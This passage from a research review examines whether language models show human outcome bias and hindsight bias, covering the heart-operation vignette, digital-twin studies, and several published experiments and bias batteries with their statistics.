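The death should lower the reviewer's confidence that the decision was good from 0.70 to 0.37. If the patient had survived, the same calculation would raise it only to 0.73. Most operations succeed whether or not the decision was good, so a failure is stronger evidence about the decision than a success. A reviewer who thinks worse of a surgeon after a death is therefore reasoning correctly. People and models that grade an AI agent's work from an incomplete record are often in the same position.

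The heart case is meant to remove this uncertainty. Readers know everything the physician is supposed to have known: the pain, the five extra years and the 8 per cent risk. Whether they consider the decision good or bad, the patient's chance of dying is the same 8 per cent. With equal likelihoods the rule gives

P(good | death) = (0.08 × 0.70) / (0.08 × 0.70 + 0.08 × 0.30) = 0.70

and the death changes nothing. Any movement in the rating is then an error.

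But a reader may reasonably doubt that the case contains everything relevant. The 8 per cent is an average over many patients, and real doctors sometimes overlook signs that a particular patient is in greater danger. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.30 probability that the physician missed such signs and that the risk was therefore 20 per cent. After a death, the probability that the decision was good falls from 0.70 to 0.48. This reader has a sound reason to lower the rating but would still count as biased in the experiment.

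One reply is that the task is to judge the decision as described, and a reader who invents missed warning signs is judging a different case. Also, only something the physician knew or should have found out can make the decision worse. If the patient died because of a hidden weakness that no examination would have found, he was unlucky, and his death doesn't make the decision any worse.

The 44 participants who rejected outcomes as a basis for judgment are the best evidence against this explanation, because their ratings shifted even though they presumably weren't treating the death as a clue. But the group was small, and the size of the effect among them is uncertain. The comprehension questions are weaker evidence, because a participant can report the 8 per cent correctly without believing that it applied to this man. A stronger test would state in the vignette that the physician had made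 every recommended check and that the risk for this patient was 8 per cent. If the effect persisted, it would be much harder to defend as inference. Aiyer and colleagues cite Sezer and colleagues (2016), who found that outcome bias shrank when people first paid attention to the decider's intentions. This fits the idea that readers use the outcome to fill in reasoning they can't see.

The replication leaves little doubt that outcomes change people's ratings of this case, but it is less clear how much of that change is a mistake. Researchers can compare a model's shift in ratings with the human shift without knowing this, but they need to know it before they call a model that shows no shift a better judge than people.

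### Two thousand digital twins

The largest published test on language models used digital twins. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,058 people in the United States in four rounds in early 2025. They answered 500 questions on their background, personality, abilities and economic preferences, and took part in 16 classic experiments on judgment. The last round repeated the experiments about two weeks after the third, with each person in the same condition, to measure how consistently people answer.

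To build a twin, Toubia and colleagues converted one participant's answers into a long text, leaving out the answers to the experiments. They gave this text to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, at temperature 0 and told it to answer new questions as the person described. They repeated this for all 2,058 participants so that they could compare the twins with the people.

One of the experiments was the heart operation, with the physician deciding. In both rounds people showed the usual bias:

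| Round | Mean rating after success | Mean rating after failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.66 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Retest | 1.64 | 1.04 | 0.60 |

The twins' ratings did not differ significantly between the two endings. All of the twins rated the decision somewhere from "correct" to "clearly correct", which is 1 to 3 on this scale. Their average must therefore lie in that range for both endings, while people who read about the death averaged about 1.

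*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes the same twins and reports an effect of d = −0.017, against 0.493 for people. (The test statistics in Toubia and colleagues' paper imply about 0.60 for people in the first round and 0.49 on the retest, so the human figure appears to be from the retest.) With about a thousand twins per version, the 95 per cent interval for the twins' d runs from roughly −0.10 to 0.07. Ratings between 1 and 3 can't have a standard deviation much above 1, so the twins' ratings shifted by at most about 0.1 points in either direction. This estimate is precise enough to call the effect absent in this experiment.

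The wording of the vignette makes the absence harder to interpret. In Toubia and colleagues' vignette, the stated risk of death was 8 per cent in the version where the operation succeeded and 2 per cent in the version where the patient died. The versions therefore differed in risk as well as outcome. The decision that ended in death was the safer one on the stated facts, so a rater who ignored the outcome and considered the risk should have preferred it.

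For the human result, this difference strengthens the case for outcome bias. People rated the riskier decision higher because it had turned out well, and the gap might have been wider if the risks had been equal. But the difference also strengthens the sceptic's argument, because a death is more surprising when the stated risk is only 2 per cent, and so more strongly suggests a missed warning sign. In the earlier calculation, replacing 8 per cent with 2 per cent lowers the probability that the decision was good, given a death, from 0.48 to 0.19.

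Because the two versions gave different risks, a zero difference in the twins' average ratings could mean that two effects cancelled out. For example, a success could have raised a twin's rating by 0.3 points while the higher risk lowered it by 0.3. The twins may equally have ignored both the ending and the risk. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but repeating it with an 8 per cent risk in both versions, as in Aiyer and colleagues' replication, would do so.

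The heart operation experiment was one of several in which the twins' answers differed from people's. Of the 16 experiments, 11 were between-subjects, and the human participants showed the published effect in ten of these. The twins fully reproduced six of the ten. They matched people on one of two anchoring questions, showed no outcome bias, reversed the sunk-cost effect (the tendency to keep using something because one has already paid for it), and all chose the safer gamble in a problem where people's choices vary. The twins matched people in two of the five within-subjects experiments.

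One of the mismatches also involved a medical decision. Participants imagined a flu that kills 10 per cent of those who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents the flu but kills 5 per cent of those who take it. About 45 per cent of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4 per cent of the twins. Toubia and colleagues suggest the twins may trust the medical profession more than people do.

Such failures hardly show in the twins' overall accuracy. Toubia and colleagues define accuracy as 1 minus the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. The twins averaged 72 per cent across all tasks, against 82 per cent for people repeating their own answers and 59 per cent for random guessing. If a person rates the physician's decision 1 and the twin rates it 2, the twin scores 83 per cent. A twin that gives the same approving answer whatever happens to the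 patient can therefore score well without showing the effect the experiment was designed to find.

Wang and colleagues asked instead whether a twin's rating reveals anything about its own person. They subtracted the average for each version from the human and twin ratings and correlated what was left:

ρ = Corr(Y − E[Y | T], Ŷ − E[Ŷ | T])

Here Y is the person's rating, Ŷ is the twin's, and T is the version they read. For the heart operation, ρ was 0.025, so knowing which of two twins was more approving barely helps predict which of the two people was. The square of ρ is the largest share of statistical uncertainty that twins could remove from a study of people. Here it is 0.06 per cent, which means that even unlimited twins would add about as much information to this study as one more human participant.

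The persona texts may contain little that bears on how someone judges a surgeon. Wang and colleagues therefore asked how far Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility, a question on which personal information should matter, and included party membership in the prompt. GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, missed the human averages by 23 points on a 100-point scale, about half the error of GPT-4.1-mini. The correlation with individuals' answers was only slightly higher, at 0.22 compared with 0.19, and a correlation of 0.22 would remove at most about 5 per cent of the uncertainty about a person's answer.

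### The same people, other models

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built twins of the same participants with six other models and gave them the same experiments. Four of the six showed outcome bias: three versions of DeepSeek (V3-0324, V3.1 and V4-Flash) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max. Google's Gemma-4-31B-it and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did not.

The unequal risks make the four positive results more convincing. These twins rated the decision higher after a success even though the stated risk was four times as great, so a preference for safer operations can't explain the difference. The two negative results are open to the same doubt as GPT-4.1-mini's, because opposite responses to the outcome and the risk could have cancelled out. Zhang and Ma's tally records whether an effect appeared, not whether it was as large as in people, so the bias in the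 four models could be weaker than, equal to or stronger than the human one.

A model that showed outcome bias did not necessarily behave like people in the other experiments. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the 16 human effects, the two older DeepSeek models seven each, Qwen six and Gemma five. The model gpt-oss-120b also reproduced six, though it did not show outcome bias. Zhang and Ma compare the twins to *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, because the twins often chose the option with the best odds or recalled a fact instead of estimating it.

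The results also differ by developer. Neither OpenAI model tested on this vignette showed the effect, while all three DeepSeek models did. Seven models are too few to tell whether this difference comes from their training data, their later training or chance, but they are enough to rule out a general claim that language models do or don't show outcome bias on this vignette.

### Why the effect might be missing

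The most favorable explanation is that the twins judged the decision soundly. On the stated facts, the operation is a good choice. The man can expect to live about 10 more years without it, or 15 if he has it and survives. Allowing for the risk of death, the operation gives him an average of 13.8 years at 8 per cent risk and 14.7 at 2 per cent, and it would also free him of pain. "Correct" is therefore a sensible rating for both versions, and the twins gave it whatever the outcome. Zhang and Ma suggest that models may learn to give such answers in training after pretraining, when developers reward helpful and correct responses.

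But a sound judge should also account for a fourfold difference in risk, and GPT-4.1-mini's twins showed no sign of doing so. The same twins made several common human errors in other experiments, including the Linda problem, so they were not free of bias in general. A twin is also supposed to share its person's biases, so if that person would condemn the surgeon after a death, an accurate twin would too.

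A second possibility is that the models approve of doctors so strongly that the outcome makes no difference. Their approval would have to be fixed, like the "correct answer" effect that Park and colleagues found in GPT-3.5, where the model gave the same response in nearly every run. This would differ from the usual ceiling effect, where answers are already at the top of the scale and can't rise, because a twin that starts at 2 has little room to reward a success but five points in which to punish a failure. After the operation failed, people's ratings spread out and some people condemned the physician, but none of GPT-4.1-mini's twins did.

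If trust in medicine were the cause, models that trust it more should show less outcome bias. The vaccine question offers a rough check:

| Respondents | Outcome bias | Refused the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| People | yes | about 45% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | yes | 9.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | no | 5.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | no | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | yes | 1.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | yes | 0.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | no | 0.2% |

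The models show no such pattern. Qwen and Gemma accepted the vaccine equally often, but only Qwen showed outcome bias. Accepting the vaccine is an imperfect sign of trust, since a model could also accept it by comparing 5 per cent with 10. Still, a favourable view of medical treatment is not enough to remove outcome bias.

The prompt could affect whether a twin shows outcome bias, because it puts hundreds of survey answers before a vignette of a few lines and has the twin predict someone else's rating instead of giving its own. Toubia and colleagues tried about a dozen variations, including shorter personas, instructions to reason first and a higher temperature, and overall accuracy stayed between 68 and 72 per cent. But accuracy is a poor guide to whether an effect is present, so outcome bias could have appeared under some of these variations. Zhang and Ma's comparison of six models is more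 informative. All six received the same personas and the same kind of instructions, but only four showed the bias. The prompt alone therefore can't explain a missing effect, though a given prompt may suppress the bias in one model and not in another.

Memorization is another possible explanation, since Baron and Hershey's paper has been cited more than a thousand times. The personas did not stop the twins from using the model's knowledge. When asked to estimate the number of African countries in the United Nations, 98.8 per cent of GPT-4.1-mini's twins gave the exact answer, 54. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the classic vignettes were in the models' training text, and a model that recognized this case would produce the same pattern as one that judged it well.

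A new vignette could separate most of these explanations. It would state the same risk whether the operation succeeded, failed or had no reported outcome. On years of life alone, the heart operation stops being worthwhile at a risk of about one in three, so a risk near that figure would make the decision close and leave a model no obvious answer to repeat. A sound judge would give the same rating after a success and a failure, and a lower one if the risk were higher. A model with a fixed approval of doctors would give favorable ratings at any risk. Setting the same decision in business or engineering would show whether the medical setting mattered, and asking the model for its own rating, without a persona, would show how much the persona affected the ratings.

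## Hindsight bias: overstating what could have been foreseen

The heart operation vignette states the patient's risk of death, so readers don't have to estimate it. Courts, accident inquiries and hospital reviews often have no such figure. They already know the harm happened when they estimate how likely it was, and hindsight bias can make it look more foreseeable than it was.

Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). His participants read about events such as an early nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of several possible endings. Participants who had first learned how the event ended gave that ending a higher probability than those who hadn't.

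### Probability, negligence and blame

Almeida and colleagues introduce the subject with an example of two friends, John and Paul, who drive home equally drunk. John hits a pedestrian, while Paul gets home without incident. People often judge John more harshly, and they can reach that verdict in different ways.

They may think an accident was more likely in John's case. Since both men were equally drunk, this is a mistake about probability, which Fischhoff measured.

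They may also call John more negligent. Negligence means failing to guard against a risk that one should have foreseen, so anyone who overestimates John's risk will tend to find him more negligent than he was, even if they apply the standard faithfully.

Or they may blame John for his bad luck. Someone can believe that both drivers took the same risk and were equally negligent, yet think John deserves more punishment because he injured somebody. Philosophers disagree about whether luck should count. But this person hasn't misjudged what John could have foreseen, so the harsher punishment is not hindsight bias. A study that records only blame can't be used to distinguish these cases.

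A higher retrospective probability is not always a mistake either. Suppose a reader is unsure whether a river floods in 10 per cent of years or in 30 per cent, and thinks the two rates equally likely. The reader's estimate for the coming year is 20 per cent. Then the river floods. A flood is three times as likely under the higher rate, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of that rate from 50 to 75 per cent, and the estimate of the yearly risk becomes

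0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 10 = 25 per cent

The flood taught the reader something about the river, so raising the estimate of its true risk from 20 to 25 per cent is sound. But if the question is what the reader would have said before the flood, or what anyone could have known then, the right answer is still 20 and moving to 25 is hindsight bias, so the wording of the question matters a great deal.

### When the model has already read the ending

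A hindsight experiment measures how far an estimate moves when the researcher reveals the outcome, so it needs a baseline estimate from someone who doesn't know the outcome. With human participants, researchers can choose an obscure event. A language model, however, may have read about even an obscure event in training, so its baseline forecast may rely partly on memory of the outcome. This problem is called lookahead bias, and unlike hindsight bias, it can occur even when the prompt doesn't reveal the outcome.

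In July 2020 the camera company Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and its shares rose by as much as 318 per cent the next day. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, only the company's name, its stock ticker and the date of the rise. They asked whether the price went up or down, and let the model answer that it did not recall. It assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up".

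They use the same query to measure how much a model remembers about any company on any date:

LAP = P(up) + P(down)

Lookahead propensity (LAP) is close to 1 when the model commits to a direction and close to 0 when it answers "unknown". The model's training text ended in December 2023. Averaged over companies, LAP was well above zero for the years the text covered and fell almost to zero in the year after. Gao and colleagues then had the model predict the next day's share price from news headlines. The predictions were better where LAP was higher, but LAP made no significant difference for dates after the training text ended, so some of the model's apparent forecasting skill was recall.

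A model can also learn an outcome through a search tool. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *HINDCAST*, point out that a model asked today to forecast the winner of the 2022 football World Cup will name Argentina with near certainty, and that a model with access to the web can look up the result. Their test poses questions from Polymarket, a betting site, after the answers are known. The model may search an archive of posts on the discussion site Reddit, but the software returns only posts written before a chosen date. Because a model could still remember the outcome without searching, Ye and colleagues also used models that predate the events.

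Lookahead bias can hide hindsight bias. Suppose a model with no memory of an event would estimate a 40 per cent chance in foresight and 55 per cent after reading the outcome, a shift of 15 points. If training has already raised its foresight estimate to 53 per cent, the measured shift is only 2 points, and the model looks almost unbiased. Telling the model to forget what it knows does not reliably fix this. Gao and colleagues cite work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) in which models kept recalling past economic figures despite instructions to respect a historical cut-off. Invented vignettes avoid the problem because they have no real outcome to remember, although a model may have seen the vignette itself in training.

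### Four models from 2023

Markus Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń (2023) asked people about probability, negligence and blame together. Almeida and colleagues repeated two of their experiments on GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Llama 2 and Gemini Pro. The models date from 2023, so the results are now mostly of historical interest, but few other experiments separate the three kinds of judgment.

In one experiment, participants read about a risky situation and estimated the probability of harm before learning what happened. Each participant then read either a bad ending or a neutral one and answered six questions. In two of them, participants estimated the objective probability of the harm and rated how far the person in the story had good reason to believe that no harm would occur. Kneer and Skoczeń reversed the scale of the second rating and called it subjective probability. In the other four, participants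 judged whether the person was reckless, negligent and to blame, and how much punishment he or she deserved.

The first estimates did not differ between the groups. Even though they had just committed to an estimate, people who then read about the harm gave significantly higher ratings for negligence, blame, punishment and both kinds of probability, with effects from about d = 0.46 to 0.83.

Almeida and colleagues took the models through the same steps, sending each one its own first estimate together with the ending, so it could have repeated that estimate. Instead, GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 gave significantly higher ratings after the bad ending on all six questions, including recklessness. Gemini Pro did so only on the two probability questions. The significant effects ranged from d = 1.43 to 5.97.

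Part of that gap arises because the models' answers varied less, which inflates d. The average standard deviation was 0.88 for the models and 1.62 for people. At that ratio, a shift equal to the largest human shift would give a d of about 1.5 in a model. That would explain the bottom of the range but not values near 6, unless the models' answers to particular questions varied far less than average. Almeida and colleagues also analyzed the ratings themselves, which avoids this problem, and found that the effect of the ending differed significantly among people and the four models on every question. They conclude that all the models except Gemini Pro were more sensitive to the outcome than people were.

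Invalid answers are a more serious weakness. The table shows how many of 100 attempts produced a full set of usable answers, and where answers differed significantly between the two endings. It also includes the second experiment, in which each respondent saw both endings.

| Model | Usable, one ending | Significant gaps | Usable, both endings | Significant gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99 | all six | 99 | blame and punishment |
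| Claude 2.1 | 77 | all six | 86 | all except objective probability |
| Llama 2 | 54 | all six | 90 | at least five of six, mostly larger than before |
| Gemini Pro | 28 | both probability questions | 27 | none |

These counts depended on how Almeida and colleagues treated out-of-range answers. Llama 2 and Gemini Pro sometimes answered questions on a scale of 1 to 7 with numbers between 10 and 70, and the researchers converted those answers instead of discarding them.

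Llama 2's first estimates already differed between the two groups (d = 0.60, p = .002), before it had read either ending. This difference could be due to chance or to the loss of almost half the answers. If the missing answers caused it, Llama 2's later gaps would partly reflect which answers remained. GPT-4, with only one answer missing, gives much better evidence that the ending itself changed the ratings.

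### Seeing both endings

The second experiment used the same stories without the first estimates. Each person saw both endings before answering, which makes it obvious that only luck separates them. People's ratings still differed between the endings on all six questions, but the effects were small except for blame and punishment, with the largest of the small effects being d = 0.26 for negligence. This is roughly what one would expect if people correct their risk estimates when they compare the endings, but still believe that someone who causes harm deserves more blame.

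GPT-4 showed an extreme form of this pattern. Its ratings of recklessness, negligence and both kinds of probability did not differ significantly between the two endings, but it still rated blame and punishment much higher after the bad ending. However, it put the objective probability at 50 per cent for both endings in all 99 usable runs. This constant answer may be a way of declining to estimate, in which case it is weak evidence that the bias was gone.

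Showing Claude 2.1 the two cases side by side only partly corrected its bias. Its effect for negligence fell from d = 5.77 to 1.73, and for recklessness from 5.21 to 1.92, both still far above the human figures. But its effect for blame rose from 4.47 to 6.37, and for punishment from 2.86 to 5.62. The comparison seems to have made its ratings of the risk more consistent while increasing the weight it gave to the harm when assigning punishment.

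In contrast, Llama 2's effects grew on every question except subjective probability, and those that grew ranged from d = 3.32 to 6.01. Llama 2 may have treated the difference between the endings as a cue to give different answers, whereas people discount it, but the experiment can't test this explanation.

The comparison between the experiments is flawed because respondents in the second one saw both endings and also skipped the first estimate. Some of the change, in both people and models, might come from the missing estimate.

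A high correlation can hide all of this. In the second experiment, GPT-4's answers on negligence no longer depended on the ending, though its answers on punishment still did. Yet its average ratings correlated at .96 with people's across the twelve combinations of question and ending. Someone who looked only at that figure would conclude that GPT-4 was an excellent stand-in for a human jury.

### Recent models told to set the outcome aside

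Three years later, Jhang tested six model configurations on probability judgments alone, with nobody to blame for the outcome. For the main experiment, Jhang used 90 short everyday situations from a public set, each with two possible outcomes. Every question was sent in a new conversation, so the same model could answer both with and without knowing the outcome.

For each outcome Jhang asked for a probability under four conditions:

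- F, foresight: the model reads only the situation.
- HI, hindsight with an instruction: it reads what happened, then estimates what one would have predicted from the situation alone, setting the outcome aside.
- HP, plain hindsight: it answers the same retrospective question without the instruction to set the outcome aside.
- PO, post-outcome: it reads what happened and then answers the original foresight question.

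The main measure is the average difference between instructed hindsight and foresight over the two outcomes, O₁ and O₂:

b = ½ × {[HI(O₁) − F(O₁)] + [HI(O₂) − F(O₂)]}

Suppose somebody leaves a full glass at the edge of a crowded table. In foresight a model gives a 40 per cent chance that the glass falls and a 20 per cent chance that a guest moves it. Told that the glass fell, it says 50. In another conversation, told that a guest moved it, it says 26. Then

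b = ½ × [(50 − 40) + (26 − 20)] = 8

and the model shows hindsight bias of 8 percentage points. If it had answered 35 and 19 instead, the result would be

b = ½ × [(35 − 40) + (19 − 20)] = −3

which means that it rated each outcome as slightly less foreseeable after learning that it had happened. Disclosing both outcomes in turn matters because the result then doesn't depend on whether the researcher happened to choose the likelier one.

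The table gives b for each configuration and the effects of changing the instruction and the answer format, all in percentage points.

| Model | b | 95% interval for b | Added shift without the instruction | Change in b with five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | −3.6 to −1.0 | +48.3 | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | −4.8 to −1.6 | +3.9 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | −1.9 | −4.0 to 0.02 | +11.0 | +1.6 |
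| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | −4.0 | −6.0 to −2.1 | +0.9 | +4.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | −2.8 to 2.8 | +49.6 | +6.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | −12.2 to −3.2 | +54.1 | +5.7 |

With the instruction, none of the six models showed the human pattern. Five of the six averages were negative, and no interval reached 3 points. A hindsight bias as large as Jhang's 5-point threshold therefore looks unlikely in any of the models on these items.

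The negative shifts deserve less confidence. Jhang had planned to test only for a positive b, and only in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the two Gemini configurations. In all four, a one-sided bound calculated in the opposite direction was below zero, but Jhang reports these bounds as descriptions, not as confirmed findings. Low-reasoning Gemini is included because its bound is one-sided; its ordinary interval just includes zero. All four average shifts are also smaller than 5 points, so even a real effect may be too small to matter.

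A model might overcorrect when told to disregard something, much as a juror might lean towards the defendant after the judge strikes out evidence against them. Jhang does not identify a cause, but mentions that the wording of the retrospective question or the models' earlier exposure to the items could also explain the result. The items come from a common-sense test published in 2011, which marks one outcome in each pair as more plausible. A model that remembers the answer could give the same figure with and without the disclosure, which would pull b towards zero. Jhang therefore does not claim that b measures hindsight bias independently of memory.

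The study is also a preprint by a single author. For the original data set, between 25 and 30 people forecast the likelihood of each outcome, but nobody asked them to reconstruct a forecast after learning the outcome. The experiment therefore shows how the models behave on these items, but not whether people would have shifted by 3 points or by 15.

Missing answers were rare, but for one item they depended on which outcome the prompt disclosed. The provider's safety filter blocked all six of that item's gpt-oss-120b prompts that disclosed the second outcome and allowed the other ten. Jhang recorded the blocked answers as missing, which left 89 complete items for that model.

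### What one instruction changed

The largest numbers in Jhang's table come from removing the instruction to set the outcome aside. Adding the resulting change to b gives the total shift from foresight to plain hindsight, where the prompt omits that instruction. The total is about 46 points for both GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3-8B, and about 50 for gpt-oss-120b. Low-reasoning Gemini moved by about 9 points, Claude Sonnet 5.5 by less than 1, and high-reasoning Gemini by about −3. GPT-6.1 Sol therefore shows a large hindsight bias without the instruction and none with it.

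GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates rose by an average of 46 points in hindsight. Because no answer can exceed 100 per cent, its foresight estimates must have averaged 54 or less, and its hindsight answers may have been close to 100. If they were, the model was probably reporting that the outcome had occurred, which doesn't answer the question. People in hindsight experiments usually give higher estimates that still fall short of certainty. The item-by-item answers could settle this. If the plain hindsight answers match those in the post-outcome condition, where 100 per cent is correct, the model was treating the two questions as the same.

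The planned tests confirmed the effect of the instruction only for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and high-reasoning Gemini, where it was smaller than 5 points. The shifts of about 50 points are descriptive, because Jhang had dropped those tests after a pilot round, but they are ten times the 5-point threshold and their intervals are far from zero. A reviewer who asks a model how foreseeable an accident was may get a figure that reflects only the fact that it happened, whether the model is biased or has misunderstood the question.

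The answer format mattered too, though less. In half of the prompts, Jhang asked for five estimates with weights that sum to 1, and used the weighted average. This format raised b in five of the six configurations, even though people sometimes judge more accurately when they average several guesses of their own. In high-reasoning Gemini, on the 89 items with complete data, b changed sign, from −4.0 with a single estimate to +0.5 with five.

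The post-outcome condition provides a simple check on that format. The model has just read that the outcome happened, so any answer below 100 per cent is an error, which Jhang averages over the two outcomes:

e = ½ × {[100 − PO(O₁)] + [100 − PO(O₂)]}

Asking for five estimates increased this error by 10.7 points in gpt-oss-120b and reduced it by 4.2 points in Claude Sonnet 5.5. The increase in gpt-oss-120b was the only confirmed effect in Jhang's study that clearly exceeded its threshold. Asking for several different estimates may lead a model to spread out its answers even when it has been given the fact in question. A lower retrospective estimate in this format can therefore reflect hedging rather than a better reconstruction of the earlier uncertainty.

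### Why the results differ

The 2023 models shifted strongly towards the outcome, while the 2026 models hardly shifted at all, at least when told to set the outcome aside. This doesn't show that newer models have overcome the bias, because the experiments differ in almost every other way and no model was tested in both.

Almeida and colleagues compared a bad ending with a neutral one, while Jhang compared a known outcome with none. Suppose a model gives a 40 per cent chance of harm before learning the outcome, 50 after learning that the harm occurred and 30 after learning that it didn't. The two endings differ by 20 points, but each differs from the original estimate by only 10, so Almeida and colleagues' earlier design can make the same bias look twice as large.

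Models could also have treated the earlier questions as requests for a verdict. In Almeida and colleagues' study, models rated blame and punishment in the same reply as probability, so a harsh view of the person could have influenced the risk estimate. Jhang had models judge everyday events in which nobody was on trial, and they gave one kind of answer per conversation. People who agree about the facts can also give different answers to most of the earlier questions, whereas Jhang asked only for an estimate from 0 to 100.

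The 2023 experiments also did not include the instruction, so Jhang's plain hindsight condition is the closer match to them. In that condition, half of the configurations moved by more than 45 points, including GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent commercial model, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that hindsight bias simply disappears as models improve. Running the 2023 stories on current models, with and without the instruction, would show how much of the difference comes from the prompt.

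Other work broadens the evidence but doesn't resolve the disagreement. Malberg and colleagues included hindsight bias in their benchmark, but the benchmark's usual score divides the shift by the larger of the two answers and can't be converted into Jhang's percentage points.

Matsuura and colleagues studied hindsight bias in medicine in *Hindsight Bias in Clinical Temporal Reasoning* (2026). According to Jhang's summary, models that compared clinical timelines changed their judgments depending on the outcome, in a way consistent with hindsight bias. The distinction between true risk and foreseeable risk is especially important with medical records. If a patient develops sepsis on Wednesday, a model should think it more likely that Monday's mild fever was an early sign, but it would be wrong to conclude that the doctor should have recognized the sepsis on Monday, when the fever was the only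 evidence.

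## Other classic experiments: which human patterns appear, vanish or reverse

Outcome bias and hindsight bias are two of several dozen human errors that researchers have looked for in language models. Most results on the others come from large batteries of tests in which the model makes its own decisions. In a smaller group of experiments, the model advises on or judges someone else's conduct, which is closer to what an LLM judge does.

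### Batteries of tests

Binz and Schulz began this work in 2022 with GPT-3. Besides their 12 vignettes, they gave it multiple-choice questions modelled on Kahneman and Tversky's, which tested for six biases. Tang and Kejriwal report that GPT-3 showed the framing effect, the certainty effect (valuing a sure outcome too highly) and overweighting (giving some information too much importance). It did not show the reflection effect (avoiding risks when standing to gain and taking them when standing to lose), the isolation effect (ignoring what the options have in common) or the usual human distortion in perceiving large and small amounts.

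Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2025), in *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, tested June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 biases. They took vignettes from the psychological literature and rewrote each one twice, once about inventory and once about another part of running a business. They ran every condition 30 times, each time in a new conversation. The models followed the human pattern in almost half of the experiments.

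The models reproduced the gambler's fallacy, at least in direction. People asked to invent a random series of coin tosses switch between heads and tails too often, as if a run of heads made tails due. Chen and colleagues asked the models for 50 tosses and measured the correlation between each toss and the next, which should be about zero if the series is random. It was −0.11 for GPT-3.5 and −0.34 for GPT-4. If heads and tails are equally common, a correlation of r means the result changes (1 − r)/2 of the time, so GPT-3.5 switched on about 55 per cent of tosses and GPT-4 on about 67 per cent.

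The models also made the conjunction error. They ranked eight statements about Linda, and a random ranking would have contained the error one time in three. Both models made it significantly more often than that on the original problem and on a rewritten one about an environmentally friendly shirt. The shirt problem was new, so the models can't have been repeating a remembered answer to it. In the inventory version, about a sustainable clothing factory, GPT-4 made the error more often than chance, but GPT-3.5 did not.

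In a third test, the human pattern was clearly absent. A bus route has ten stations, and the respondent says how many different patterns of 2, 5 or 8 stops are possible. The correct answers are 45, 252 and 45. People's estimates fall as the number of stops rises, because patterns with few stops are easier to imagine. The models' median answer was correct in every condition. But a model that knows the formula doesn't need to imagine bus routes, so the test mostly shows that it can do the calculation. It doesn't show whether vivid examples would mislead the same model on a question without a formula.

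Chen and colleagues found the models fairly consistent between the original and the rewritten vignettes, and are therefore optimistic about using them in new settings. But the rewritten problems aren't always equivalent to the originals. In the original question about base rates, a disease affects one person in 1,000 and a test wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 2 per cent chance of being ill, assuming the test misses nobody. In the inventory version, one phone in 1,000 is defective and 5 per cent of *returned* phones turn out to be undamaged. Read literally, that means 95 per cent of returned phones are defective, however rare defects are overall. A model that answered 2 per cent to both questions would look consistent, but its second answer would be wrong.

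Malberg and colleagues ran the largest battery, which covered 30 biases and 20 models. They picked the biases that management researchers discuss most and wrote two templates for each, differing only in the detail that should trigger the bias. GPT-4o then filled the gaps in the templates to suit 200 managerial decisions, such as whether to proceed to the next phase of a drug trial. Five variants for each pairing of bias and decision gave 30,000 tests. They checked 300 of these by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the result.

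The general form of their bias score, of which the formula given earlier is a special case, compares how far each answer lies from a reference point:

m = k × (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the reference points for the two answers. In most of the tests both are zero, which gives the simpler formula. To see what a reference point does, suppose a manager's budget decision mentions an anchor of 80 per cent, and take the anchor as the reference for both answers. A model allocates 40 per cent without the anchor and 60 per cent with it. Its distance from the anchor has shrunk from 40 to 20, so with k = 1

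m = (40 − 20) / 40 = 0.5

A positive score means the model's answer moved in the same direction as people's answers do, here towards the anchor. If the model had instead dropped to 30 per cent, its distance from the anchor would have grown to 50 and the score would be (40 − 50) / 50 = −0.2, a reversal.

Averaged over the 20 models, most scores were positive. Framing scored 0.41, anchoring 0.39, hindsight bias 0.33, and the halo effect (one good quality raises ratings of unrelated ones) 0.34. Besides status-quo bias, only the disposition effect, investors' habit of selling shares that have risen and keeping those that have fallen, was strongly negative. Malberg and colleagues read this reversal, too, as a preference for change.

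No people took these tests, so a score of 0.41 for framing shows that the models are biased in the same direction as people, but not whether their bias is weaker, similar or stronger. Scores also varied widely between models. In-group bias averaged 0.41, but it was 0.00 in GPT-4o and 0.85 in Llama 3.1 8B.

The same caution applies to tallies across studies. Tang and Kejriwal count at least thirteen human heuristics and biases that models have shown, and seven that they have not. Those totals combine results from GPT-3 and GPT-4, and from tasks as different as gambles and stock ordering, so they don't describe any single model.

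### Advice on moral dilemmas

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models directly with people on decisions that somebody else had to make. In the first study, a representative sample of 285 Americans answered 22 realistic dilemmas, which set either a person's own interest against the common good or the benefits of an act against a moral rule forbidding it. The models either advised on the decision or answered as a research participant would. In the preprint, the models were GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.

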